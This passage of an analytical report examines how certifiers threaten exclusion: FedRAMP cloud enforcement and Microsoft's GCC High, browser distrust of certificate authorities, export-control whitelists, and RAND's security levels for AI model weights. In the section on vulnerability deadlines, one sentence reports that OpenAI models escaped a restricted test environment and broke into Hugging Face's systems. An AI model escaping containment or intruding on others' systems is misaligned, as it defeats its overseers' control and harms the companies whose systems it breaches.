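GAO made 12 recommendations. Veterans Affairs agreed with those addressed to it, the State Department neither agreed nor disagreed, and the Small Business Administration did not comment. The audit covered agencies rather than providers, and its sample was not representative, so it can't show how many certified services are insecure. But GAO had found similar gaps at four other agencies in 2023, and in 2024 it found that 17 of the 24 largest agencies had no guidance requiring a repair plan from a cloud provider that broke its agreement. An agency without such a requirement would find it hard to begin the escalation that the playbook recommends.

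### Fewer people to check

FedRAMP was in trouble before it lost most of its workforce. FedRAMP (2025) said the programme had been in crisis at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, when final approval took more than a year and sometimes almost two. Only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

In March 2025, MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled* reported that FedRAMP had about 18 full-time employees and was losing all of its contractors, who had numbered about 80 a few months earlier. FedRAMP had also begun cancelling its monthly monitoring meetings with approved providers. A year later, it had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, according to ProPublica.

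Meanwhile, the number of approved services rose from 374 in March 2025 to the 557 listed in FedRAMP's Marketplace in early November 2026. Including contractors, FedRAMP had about one worker for every four services before the cuts and now has about one for every 23. Automation may make up for some of the difference, since the newer type of certification relies on measurements that computers can collect and check, but it is less likely to replace a reviewer who notices that a diagram is missing.

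FedRAMP's stated purpose has changed too. White House guidance from 2024 called for an expert programme that could test providers' security claims. GSA has since told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. This moves much of the certifier's work to the agencies, and GAO's audit suggests many of them are not doing it.

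### Silence as a trigger

The Consolidated Rules for 2026, which took effect in July, give FedRAMP itself a more visible role in enforcement. It can demand a corrective action plan, publicly mark a service as "In Remediation", and revoke its certificate. According to FedRAMP's changelog, the Marketplace has shown this status since 17 July 2026, along with a flag for corrective action plans and a history of each certificate. The public mark is a useful intermediate penalty because it warns customers without forcing them to switch services.

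The new rules also abolished the dated repair lists that providers submitted each month. Instead, providers now list the weaknesses they have accepted. FedRAMP explains that providers had mostly used the repair lists to accept weaknesses for long periods anyway. They could use corrective action plans the same way if FedRAMP lets them keep extending the plans.

FedRAMP first used the new penalties widely to enforce a rule about email. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an emergency directive about attacks on Cisco equipment, and FedRAMP found that its messages about the directive were not reaching cloud providers. From January 2026 it required every provider to keep a working email address for urgent messages. The penalties grew harsher by date, with public notice from March, removal from the Marketplace from May, and a three-month ban on relisting from July. Because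 they rose on the same dates for every provider, a provider first caught late could not count on a mild penalty.

FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports the results of a test in March, in which FedRAMP wrote to 635 services and 80 per cent replied. Even in the highest security category, about one in eight services did not reply.

By the July 2026 test, the grace period had ended, and FedRAMP warned that it would revoke the certificates of providers that did not respond. This time 652 services (99 per cent) responded and 10 did not. The threat of revocation probably helped, but it was not the only change. Providers had had months to correct their addresses, and FedRAMP sent non-responders four reminders, searched its records for other contacts and asked agencies that used the services for help. Answering an email also takes almost no effort, so even a weak threat should be enough. The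 improvement is therefore weak evidence that the same threat would make a provider rebuild an insecure system.

A failure to respond to the test at least shows directly that an urgent warning might not get through. A small staff can test every service four times a year.

### What happened to the ten

FedRAMP named the ten services on 22 July 2026 and scheduled revocation for 5 August unless their providers first submitted corrective action plans for complying by the end of the month. Providers that had replied late also had to submit plans. FedRAMP told all agencies about these providers but promised not to name them publicly if they met the deadline.

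The ten included products from large companies, such as Accenture's federal business, CGI Federal and Aruba Networks, as well as a security robot and an electric-vehicle charging system. Seven were in class C and three in class B, so none was in the most demanding class. At least some had few federal customers. FedRAMP's *Knightscope Autonomous Security Robot (Knightscope ASR)* listed one agency authorization for the robot before the test and no reuse by other agencies. FedRAMP's *Rectitude 369 Government Cloud (Formerly GDT)* listed one authorization and five reuses. The government could replace services like these fairly cheaply, so a threat to revoke their certificates is believable.

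By mid-November FedRAMP had not announced whether it had revoked any of the ten certificates, and neither its changelog nor its index of public notices reports an outcome. The deadline fell around the time FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, was on leave. GSA put him on leave around the beginning of August after his comments about veterans' hiring preference, and *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026) reported his return on 26 August. Nothing public connects his absence to the outcome for the ten services.

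There appears to be no public count of the certificates FedRAMP has revoked for poor security, and none of the notices it published between February and mid-November 2026 announces such a revocation. The number can't be inferred from departures from the Marketplace, because a service can also leave when it has no federal customers or its owner has closed it. It also can't be inferred from the difference between the 662 services in the July test and the 557 certified in November, because the email rule also covers services still seeking certification.

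### A harder deadline

New rules on fixing security flaws will be a much harder test of FedRAMP's threat to revoke certificates. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certificate under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, but FedRAMP will tell all agencies about the plan. FedRAMP (2026) promises that after that date it will revoke the certificate of every service that does not follow the rules.

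Under the older process, a provider scanned its systems monthly and fixed flaws largely according to a severity score. It must now work out whether an attacker could probably reach a flaw from the internet and exploit it. It must assume that attackers can automate the attack unless it has evidence otherwise. The provider must meet CISA's deadlines for flaws that attackers are known to be using, unless it has a valid technical reason not to. While it prepares a full repair, it can protect a system by, for example, disconnecting the vulnerable part from the internet.

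FedRAMP had planned to make these rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It brought both dates forward after CISA issued a directive in June 2026 that set earlier deadlines for agencies. Providers had to confirm in the July email test that they would adopt the rules by December, according to FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026). A promise on a web form doesn't show that a provider has made progress, and FedRAMP planned to use its next test to ask providers how far they had got.

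Some companies say they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports Waterman's response that such companies should not be allowed to sell to agencies. Waterman spoke after OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defenders who take weeks to fix a flaw will struggle against attackers as fast as these models.

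FedRAMP could plausibly revoke dozens of little-used certificates in March 2027. Revoking the certificate of a provider that half the government relies on would be much harder, and FedRAMP may prefer to extend the grace period. According to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, the last grace periods under the 2026 rules expire on 1 February 2028, when services that still fall short lose their certificates.

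### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it for its own use in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft examined it. FedRAMP received it for review that April. Agencies could use it while the review continued, and its "in process" listing on the FedRAMP Marketplace helped Microsoft sell it.

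FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved through each part of the system and where encryption protected it. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where along the data's path the system encrypted and decrypted it. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. They sent Microsoft a template, but the diagrams it returned never satisfied them.

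In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, Microsoft's cheaper government cloud, and stole emails from senior officials. After a call with the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, believed it would support him if he stood firm. That October he ended the review of GCC High. By then his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 detailed technical sessions with Microsoft. He told the company it would have to start again if it still wanted approval.

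Microsoft objected and sought the Justice Department's support. At a meeting in December 2023, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. The department's chief information officer backed him and criticised FedRAMP's work. The department had already moved its staff to GCC High, and reversing the move would have been expensive and technically difficult. The department also considered GCC High an improvement on the government's old data centres.

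Waterman became director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence, but finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

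FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, nearly five years after the review began. According to the reviewers' summary, the main reason was that refusal would affect several agencies already using the product. The reviewers judged approval with continuing oversight to be better value. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report that described the deficiencies and warned agencies of unknown risks.

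Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation throughout, fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions of its approval. It also says that FedRAMP never told it about the reviewers' damning conclusion. Bergin conceded that something was always missing from the diagrams, but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for how to draw them. His complaint is partly fair, because a member can't reliably meet a baseline that the certifier hasn't written down. But it doesn't explain why the second team, which no longer insisted on the diagrams, also struggled to get what it needed.

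The reviewers could not tell whether GCC High was secure, and a certifier that approves a service without knowing that has effectively stopped certifying it. The case also fits the prediction that a club will rarely exclude a member it depends on, although GCC High was formally still an applicant. Refusing an applicant ought to be easier than expelling a member, but FedRAMP had let agencies adopt the product before it reached a decision, so refusal would have caused most of the disruption of a revocation. Each year of delay brought in more users and made refusal harder.

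### The assessor's position

A former reviewer says that Microsoft's two assessors on GCC High, Coalfire and then Kratos, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get complete information from the company. Kratos rejects this account and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Kratos also says it stands by its recommendation of the product and would never approve something it could not fully vet.

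FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder and put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could eventually have led to the firm losing its recognition. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors extra training. So FedRAMP was willing to threaten the assessor, which it could replace, over a review that ended with FedRAMP approving Microsoft. Bergin had a point when he argued that a regulator that picks the auditors and then rejects their answers has a problem with its auditors.

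Threatening assessors can still be worthwhile. An assessor that could lose its whole FedRAMP business has a reason to resist any one client, especially if it has many clients. The threat works less well when one client is very large, because the assessor may fear losing that client more than it fears the certifier.

Prosecutors are another check on false information. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about the security of a cloud platform and hiding its faults from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government's attention. Criminal law can deter lies, but it does little about a provider that never gives a clear answer.

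### How browser makers drop certificate authorities

Makers of web browsers and operating systems act as a different kind of certifier, and they have repeatedly excluded large members over security. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. A company called a certificate authority checks this and issues the site a digital certificate. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each keep a list of the authorities their browsers or operating systems trust, and visitors to a site with a certificate from anyone else see a warning. The trusted authorities form something close to a weakest-link club, because almost any of them can vouch for almost any site, and an attacker needs to fool or break into only one.

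In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of some 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the browser makers, who learned of it in late August after an Iranian user reported a strange warning. The browser makers withdrew trust in DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt three weeks later. The Dutch government had relied on DigiNotar for many of its own sites, so Mozilla at first exempted the government's certificates and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by about a week.

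Symantec was a far bigger target because, by one estimate, it had issued more than 30 per cent of the web's valid certificates in 2015. That year its staff created test certificates for Google's web address without permission. Google responded by requiring Symantec to record every new certificate in public logs from June 2016. In January 2017 a researcher searching such logs found more improper certificates. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and said only 127 were faulty.

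Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Symantec had already sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates. Google's first penalty had made Symantec easier to monitor, which produced evidence that helped justify the exclusion. A club that isn't yet willing to expel a large member could likewise start with a penalty that makes the member easier to monitor.

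In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, whose customers included major banks. Google cited years of rule-breaking and unkept promises to improve, though nobody had shown that an attacker had exploited Entrust's mistakes. That spring Entrust had missed a five-day deadline to cancel more than 26,000 certificates with a small formatting error. As with FedRAMP's email test, the delay mattered mainly as evidence of how the company might respond in an emergency. Certificates issued before the November cut-off remained valid until they expired. Entrust later sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

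Google did the same to two more certificate authorities in 2025. Chrome stopped trusting certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian firm.

### Why exclusion was easier there

A browser maker loses little by excluding a certificate authority, because many others sell nearly identical certificates and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, has given them away since 2015. A website owner can often switch in an afternoon. An agency that leaves GCC High, by contrast, has to move years of email and documents, retrain its staff and find another product that meets its security rules. Browser makers also don't depend on the certificates for their own work, whereas the Justice Department was both Microsoft's customer and a judge of its product.

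The evidence against a certificate authority is mostly public. Anyone can inspect a website's certificate, and since 2018 Chrome has required authorities to log all new ones. Outsiders can therefore find mistakes that auditors missed, which matters because authorities pay their auditors too. DigiNotar had passed its audits. In 2016, after a Chinese authority called WoSign had backdated certificates to evade a ban on weak cryptography, Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from the Hong Kong office of WoSign's auditor. Google runs its own authority, so a competitor could suspect its motives, but others can check the public evidence. Microsoft's customers could not do this with GCC High because FedRAMP did not publish its reviewers' findings.

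Gradual cut-offs helped as well. When Google stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, every existing site kept working, and the owners could switch issuers when they next renewed. The Defense Department's invalidation of a contractor's clearance similarly stops new classified contracts but can let current ones continue. FedRAMP could have barred new agencies from adopting GCC High in 2020 while it waited for the diagrams. That would not have changed the Justice Department's risk, but a later refusal would have disrupted fewer agencies.

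This kind of cut-off suits certificates because they expire. In 2024 a certificate could last no more than about 13 months, so Entrust's existing ones would all expire within that time. A cloud service can keep its existing customers indefinitely, so a certifier that exempts them from the cut-off must still decide when they have to leave.

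## Before-and-after comparisons: export-control whitelists

Customs data record trade by product and month, so economists can compare a country's trade before and after it loses its place on an export whitelist. Nobody can make this comparison with secret intelligence. Economists have studied Japan's removal of South Korea in 2019 most closely. The American removal of four chip plants in China at the end of 2025 is too recent for such studies, but it is an early example of a milder alternative to exclusion, a licence that the government must renew every year.

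### How a whitelist works

Many goods have both military and civilian uses, and checking every shipment would overwhelm licensing offices. Exporting governments therefore sort countries into groups and apply lighter controls to the ones they trust. An American exporter can send many controlled goods to close allies under a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers about three dozen countries and requires the foreign buyer to promise in writing to follow US rules.

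Japan's list works much the same way. A Japanese company can use a bulk licence, valid for up to three years, to send most controlled goods to a whitelisted country. For other countries, it more often needs an individual licence, which requires it to describe the product and its final user each time. Before 2019, the list had 27 countries, and South Korea was the only one in Asia.

The United States can also whitelist a single foreign site as a validated end-user (VEU). The rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-licensing agency, cover sites in China and India. The programme began in 2007, and a 2024 rule opened it to data centres.

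A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes other agencies decides which sites qualify. It considers whether a site has used controlled goods only for proper purposes, how well it has followed US export rules, and whether its host government supports international export controls. Sites must agree to inspections by US officials and promptly report any important change in their circumstances. Officials also review their records periodically. Sites in China may use the goods only for civilian purposes.

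The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to add a site but only a majority to remove one. A single agency can therefore block an admission but not a removal, though it can appeal to a more senior committee. This ought to make the threat of removal more credible. But the rules list no grounds for removal. They make the status "subject to revision, suspension or revocation" without requiring the committee to find a fault or offer a corrective action plan, so a site can lose its status even if it has kept all the conditions.

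### Japan removes South Korea

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. The ruling angered Japan's government, which considered such claims settled by a 1965 treaty. On 1 July 2019 the government announced two changes to its export controls, which CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, lists separately. From 4 July, exporters needed individual licences to send South Korea three chemicals used in chipmaking: hydrogen fluoride, photoresists and fluorinated polyimide. In August Japan made the second change, taking South Korea off the whitelist.

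Japan's stated reason was security. The South China Morning Post's *Japan South Korea trade war* reports that Yoshihide Suga, the chief cabinet secretary, denied any retaliation and said that the "mutual trust" behind the export system had eroded. But he also complained that South Korea had not found a satisfactory answer to the wartime labour dispute, which is unrelated to the security of chemicals. Officials mentioned improper handling of exports to South Korea but did not publish the details.

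South Korea called the controls retaliation for the court ruling. Japanese television then reported that South Korea had caught 156 unauthorised exports of strategic goods between 2015 and early 2019. The Korean government replied that catching them showed its enforcement worked. A member that detects and discloses its own failures gives the certifier evidence to use against that member, as American defence contractors do when they report spills of classified information.

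In August, South Korea announced that it would end an agreement under which the two countries exchanged military secrets, many of them about North Korea. In September, it removed Japan from its own whitelist and complained to the World Trade Organization. The United States, which needed both allies to cooperate, pressed South Korea to keep the agreement. South Korea suspended its decision on 22 November, a few hours before the agreement would have lapsed. Japan therefore risked more than lost chemical sales by excluding South Korea. In the theory's terms, an excluded member can retaliate through another club in which the excluder needs its help.

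Japan's response to South Korea's reforms is the best evidence about Japan's motives. Japan had made three complaints: officials from the two countries no longer met to discuss export controls, South Korean law did not adequately cover ordinary goods that might go into conventional weapons, and South Korea had too few people enforcing its controls. By May 2020 South Korea had resumed the talks, amended its law and enlarged its licensing office, but Japan did not restore South Korea's whitelist status.

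On 6 March 2023 a new South Korean government proposed that a Korean foundation compensate the wartime workers. Japan lifted the special controls on the three chemicals 17 days later and put South Korea back on the whitelist in July. South Korea withdrew its trade complaint, restored Japan to its own list and fully reinstated the intelligence agreement. Japanese officials said they had found South Korea's export controls improved, which may be true. But South Korea had made those improvements almost three years earlier, and Japan recognized them only after the compensation proposal. Another government on Japan's list would reasonably conclude that good relations with Japan mattered more than good export controls.

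### What happened to trade

Japan had chosen products that South Korea could not easily replace. The Heritage Foundation (2019) put Japan's share of world supply at 94 per cent for fluorinated polyimide, 92 per cent for photoresists and 70 per cent for hydrogen fluoride. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride were worth only about $73 million in 2018, yet semiconductors made up about a fifth of the country's exports.

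Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, measured the effect using monthly Japanese exports from January 2017 to May 2021. They compared exports of the chemicals to South Korea with exports of the same chemicals to other countries and of other products to South Korea. For hydrogen fluoride, their model is in essence

log(exports) = *β*·*K* + country-month effect + product-month effect + country-product effect,

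where *K* is 1 for hydrogen fluoride sent to South Korea after the controls began and 0 for everything else. A similar term covers the other two chemicals. The three effects do the same job as in the adequacy study, absorbing for example a slump in everything South Korea buys from Japan or a change in world demand for hydrogen fluoride.

They estimated *β* at −2.11, which means that the value of hydrogen fluoride exports fell by about 88 per cent. The quantity fell by 97.5 per cent. A second version of the model estimates each period separately. Converted into percentages, its results for hydrogen fluoride, measured against 2017 and the comparison group, are:

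| Period | Change in value | Change in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +37% | −31% |
| January to June 2019 | +7% | −61% |
| July to December 2019 | −92% | −99.9% |
| 2020 | −83% | −95% |
| January to May 2021 | −85% | −95% |

The quantity had already fallen well before the controls, so the controls do not explain all of the decline. But the value dropped suddenly in July 2019. Makioka and Zhang calculate that the effect on value would remain distinguishable from zero even if the underlying trends had diverged nine times as much after the controls as before.

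Makioka and Zhang's comparison overstates South Korea's loss if the comparison countries gained from it. Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by about 95 per cent relative to the comparison group, perhaps because exporters redirected what South Korea no longer bought. Makioka and Zhang therefore repeat the estimate without the main alternative buyers. Ordinary tests of statistical error are also unreliable because the controls covered only three products, so they add a method that builds an artificial comparison from a weighted mix of unaffected cases.

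The price per kilogram of the remaining exports rose almost fivefold relative to the comparison group. Much of this rise probably came from a change in what Japan shipped rather than from higher prices for the same products. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains*, Japan held up exports of liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months, until mid-November. In the meantime, it approved some exports of the gas form, which is more expensive.

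Exports of the other two chemicals did not fall. Japan had restricted only some of the grades in each customs category, including the photoresist for the most advanced chips but not ordinary photoresist. It began approving photoresist shipments in August and returned some of them to bulk licences in December. The damage from a whitelist removal therefore depended more on how quickly the government granted licences than on the change in formal status.

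### Where the new supply came from

South Korea bought more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan, and more photoresist from Belgium. But the Belgian photoresist probably came from a joint venture controlled by JSR, a Japanese company, and Makioka and Zhang suspect that some Japanese hydrogen fluoride reached South Korea through the United States.

Production inside South Korea also grew, both at Korean companies and at the local subsidiaries of Japanese ones. Soulbrain, a Korean chemical company, expanded its plant and by January 2020 could mass-produce the very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers need. Makioka and Zhang's production figures are a before-and-after comparison without a control group. In August 2019, the Korean government had also announced 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) of investment over seven years. The growth might owe as much to this public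 money as to the controls, although the government would probably not have spent it without them.

Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, studied the accounts of listed Korean companies. They found that the controls led companies capable of making the restricted materials to buy more physical assets, but not to spend more on research. These companies apparently already knew, or nearly knew, how to make the chemicals, but had no reason to build the factories while Japanese supply was reliable. This would explain why substitution was quick, and why it might be slower in an industry where companies lack that knowledge. The response also differed between chemicals, and Kim (2024) reproduces these differences with a simple model of how producers choose their suppliers.

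The trade did not recover once Japan began approving licences. In early 2021, more than a year after the liquid shipments resumed, Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea were still about 85 per cent below their 2017 value, relative to the comparison group. Customers had qualified new suppliers and no longer trusted the old arrangement. In the theory's terms, South Korea had raised its outside option *w*, so a second Japanese threat over hydrogen fluoride would be much weaker than the first.

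The evidence for this is strong for hydrogen fluoride but weak for the other two chemicals, since Japan kept most of its sales of those. A threatened member builds substitutes where it can, and a certifier may not learn which substitutes the member can build until after it has made the threat.

### Four chip plants lose their status

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, including to foreign-owned factories there. It exempted the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix for a year, and in 2023 gave them open-ended VEU status for equipment. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC received the same treatment for its Nanjing plant.

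The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three plants from the validated end-user list. Samsung owned one, SK Hynix owned another, and the third, in Dalian, was still listed under Intel, which had sold it to SK Hynix. Hawkins and Lee (2025), in *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies*, report that American officials told TSMC directly that its plant was being removed, because they had never published the plant's status. All four plants lost their status on 31 December 2025.

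The published rule gives no reason and states only that the committee "determined to remove" the three plants. In its announcement, the bureau said it was closing "export control loopholes" that put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage". Neither document contains an allegation that any plant had diverted equipment, refused an inspection or failed to protect anything. The companies had held their status on condition that they met security requirements and disclosed certain information to the US government, and they lost that status even though they met these conditions.

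The bureau expected the removals to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year. Filling in the forms would take about half an hour each, or 495 hours in total. Delays would be a far greater burden, because a chip plant constantly needs spare parts and chemicals, and nobody could be sure how long the bureau would take to approve each application.

### One year at a time

In the end, the plants do not seem to have lost even a day of access. On 30 December 2025, Reuters reported that the United States had granted Samsung and SK Hynix licences for all of 2026. TSMC also received one for its Nanjing plant. The new licences limit quantities and cover equipment to keep the plants running, but not equipment to upgrade or expand them (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*).

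Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* points out that each renewal of a yearly licence gives the United States a chance to change the conditions or refuse. This appeals to a certifier because officials can tighten limits gradually, without shutting down factories that supply much of the world's memory chips. The EU has similar leverage over Britain through an adequacy decision, though that comes up for renewal only every six years.

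The drawback is that a member with a one-year licence cannot count on a second year, which lowers its discount factor *d* and makes it harder to deter. In the earlier example, with a yearly loss of 100, a 10 per cent chance of exclusion and *d* at 0.9, the threat could keep a member complying at costs of up to about 47. If yearly renewal doubles the chance of exclusion but lowers *d* to 0.7, the limit falls to about 32. These numbers are invented, and a certifier could avoid the problem by making renewal almost automatic for members that meet a published baseline. The Commerce Department has published no such baseline for the chip plants.

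The companies still have much to negotiate, as the talks over 2027 licences show. In early November 2026, AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported that SK Hynix and the department were still discussing a licence for equipment to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027. The existing licence had less than two months left.

SK Hynix also wanted a separate licence to fill an empty room at Dalian with American equipment. According to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), the company argued that this would not count as expansion because it had built the room in 2023. It had considerable leverage because its American subsidiary, Solidigm, was planning to spend about $45 billion on two memory-chip plants in New York, partly with money from increased production at Dalian. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials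 nearly ten times after late August, but the department neither approved the licence nor formally refused it.

*SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), published in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports that in early December Solidigm gave up its option to lease the New York site. Solidigm says it is still considering locations around the world. It had also shelved a plan to raise money on the stock market, so the licence dispute may not be the only reason it gave up the site.

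The American government was prepared to disappoint a company it depends on. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that the government is burdening firms whose investment and cooperation it needs. But much of this burden comes from the ban on expansion, which the government could have attached to a five-year licence as easily as to a one-year licence. Yearly renewal has so far preserved American leverage with less disruption than cutting off the plants would have caused. One completed renewal is not much evidence, though, and the government has used that leverage to limit Chinese production rather than to improve anybody's security.

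### Are the chipmakers building substitutes?

Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating equipment from AMEC, a Chinese manufacturer, for their factories in China. They began testing AMEC's etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, about two years earlier, so doubts about American supply had prompted the tests before the removals. Neither company had decided to use the machines widely. Both rejected the report, according to Evertiq's *Samsung och SK Hynix testar kinesisk halvledarutrustning* (2026).

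Other reports suggest the opposite. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, describes the two companies replacing some Chinese equipment with machines from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, in case American rules become stricter. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that they are also spending more on equipment for their Chinese plants through 2027, which they would have good reason to do if they feared losing access later.

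These reports are consistent if the companies are preparing for several outcomes at once, but they don't show that Samsung or SK Hynix has found a replacement for American machines. An advanced etching machine is much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride, which a Korean firm already nearly knew how to make. South Korea's experience with that chemical therefore shows what can happen after a threat, but we can't use it to predict what the chipmakers will manage.

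### Australia, Britain and Canada

The United States has also rewarded better controls with easier access. In December 2023 Congress offered Australia and Britain, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact, an exemption from most arms-export licensing if the State Department certified that their export controls were comparable to American ones. In April 2024 the department reported that it could not yet certify either country.

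Australia had just passed a law that would make it a crime, from September 2024, to give controlled technology to many foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Britain's National Security Act of 2023 had created new offences for disclosing protected information. The State Department certified both countries in August 2024, and the exemption began on 1 September. The Australian government expected the exemption to cover more than 70 per cent of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed arms licences.

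Only vetted companies and agencies can use the exemption, and the United States keeps a list of technologies that still need a licence. Australia and Britain were also building submarines with the Americans and had strong reasons to tighten their laws anyway. But Australia wrote its law largely to qualify for the exemption, despite objections from universities that feared it would harm their work with foreign researchers. Like Japan and South Korea before their adequacy decisions, Australia changed its law while the other side could still refuse.

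Canada has had a similar exemption for decades. In April 1999 the State Department sharply reduced it after finding that some buyers had used Canada to pass American military technology to countries that could not have bought it directly. Canada changed its law and created a programme that registers companies handling controlled goods and screens the people who run and work for them. The United States restored most of the exemption in 2001.

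Canada lost its exemption because technology was leaking, knew what it had to fix, and regained most of the exemption about two years later by fixing it. It probably helped that American manufacturers relied on Canadian suppliers and also wanted the exemption back. South Korea fixed its export controls within a year but had to wait for a settlement over wartime labour before it was reinstated.

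## Security reports and breaches: can weight protection be checked?

The United States could cut back Canada's exemption in 1999 because it had found American technology in countries that weren't supposed to have it. A stolen model leaves much less evidence, since the thief can run it on private machines. A club that wanted to decertify members over weight security would therefore have to judge them mainly by their precautions. It would need a baseline that an assessor can check those precautions against, and the usual starting point is a scale RAND published in 2024.

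### Five levels, five attackers

RAND grades security by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 | Prompt software updates; basic access limits |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers, not on staff laptops |
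| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies in central, monitored systems; a programme to spot disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware that protects weights even while the model runs |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks; physical limits on how fast data can leave |

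The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the researchers built the scale by identifying 38 distinct ways to attack weights, estimating how feasible each was for each class of attacker, and recommending preliminary benchmarks for each level. Each level therefore refers to both a class of attacker and a list of precautions that RAND thought would stop it. An assessor can fairly easily check whether the precautions are in place, but can't easily check whether they would work.

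The same state agency could be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, and the difference is how badly it wants the model. A reader commenting on the essay *The Checklist* argues that SL4 would be insufficient for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, because such a model would be an obvious top-priority target. If that's right, the level a developer needs depends partly on how attractive its models have become to attackers, and a fixed baseline will go out of date.

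Even the lower levels are not trivial to meet. Keeping weights on researchers' own computers, including laptops, would fail SL2, but *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that this still sometimes happens.

### Work on the fifth level

RAND judged in a 2024 study that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the study's lead author, Nevo, later proposed a national programme to reach SL5. A task force has since begun writing the detailed requirements. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

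Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May. It adapts the US government's main catalogue of security controls, which FedRAMP also uses, so many assessors already know the format. An updated edition, also from 2026, contains 43 controls and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan those years ahead.

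The design in *Security Architecture* keeps the weights in an enclave inside a single facility. The enclave's connection to the outside is physically too slow to carry the weights away, even if other defences fail. A developer that needs to move more data than the connection allows must carry it on encrypted drives. The facility follows parts of the US directive on rooms used for secret intelligence.

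These rules make it hard to train one model across several sites, and the drafters have asked for ideas. *Open Questions* lists other gaps, such as whether AI chips that meet the hardware requirements will be available in time.

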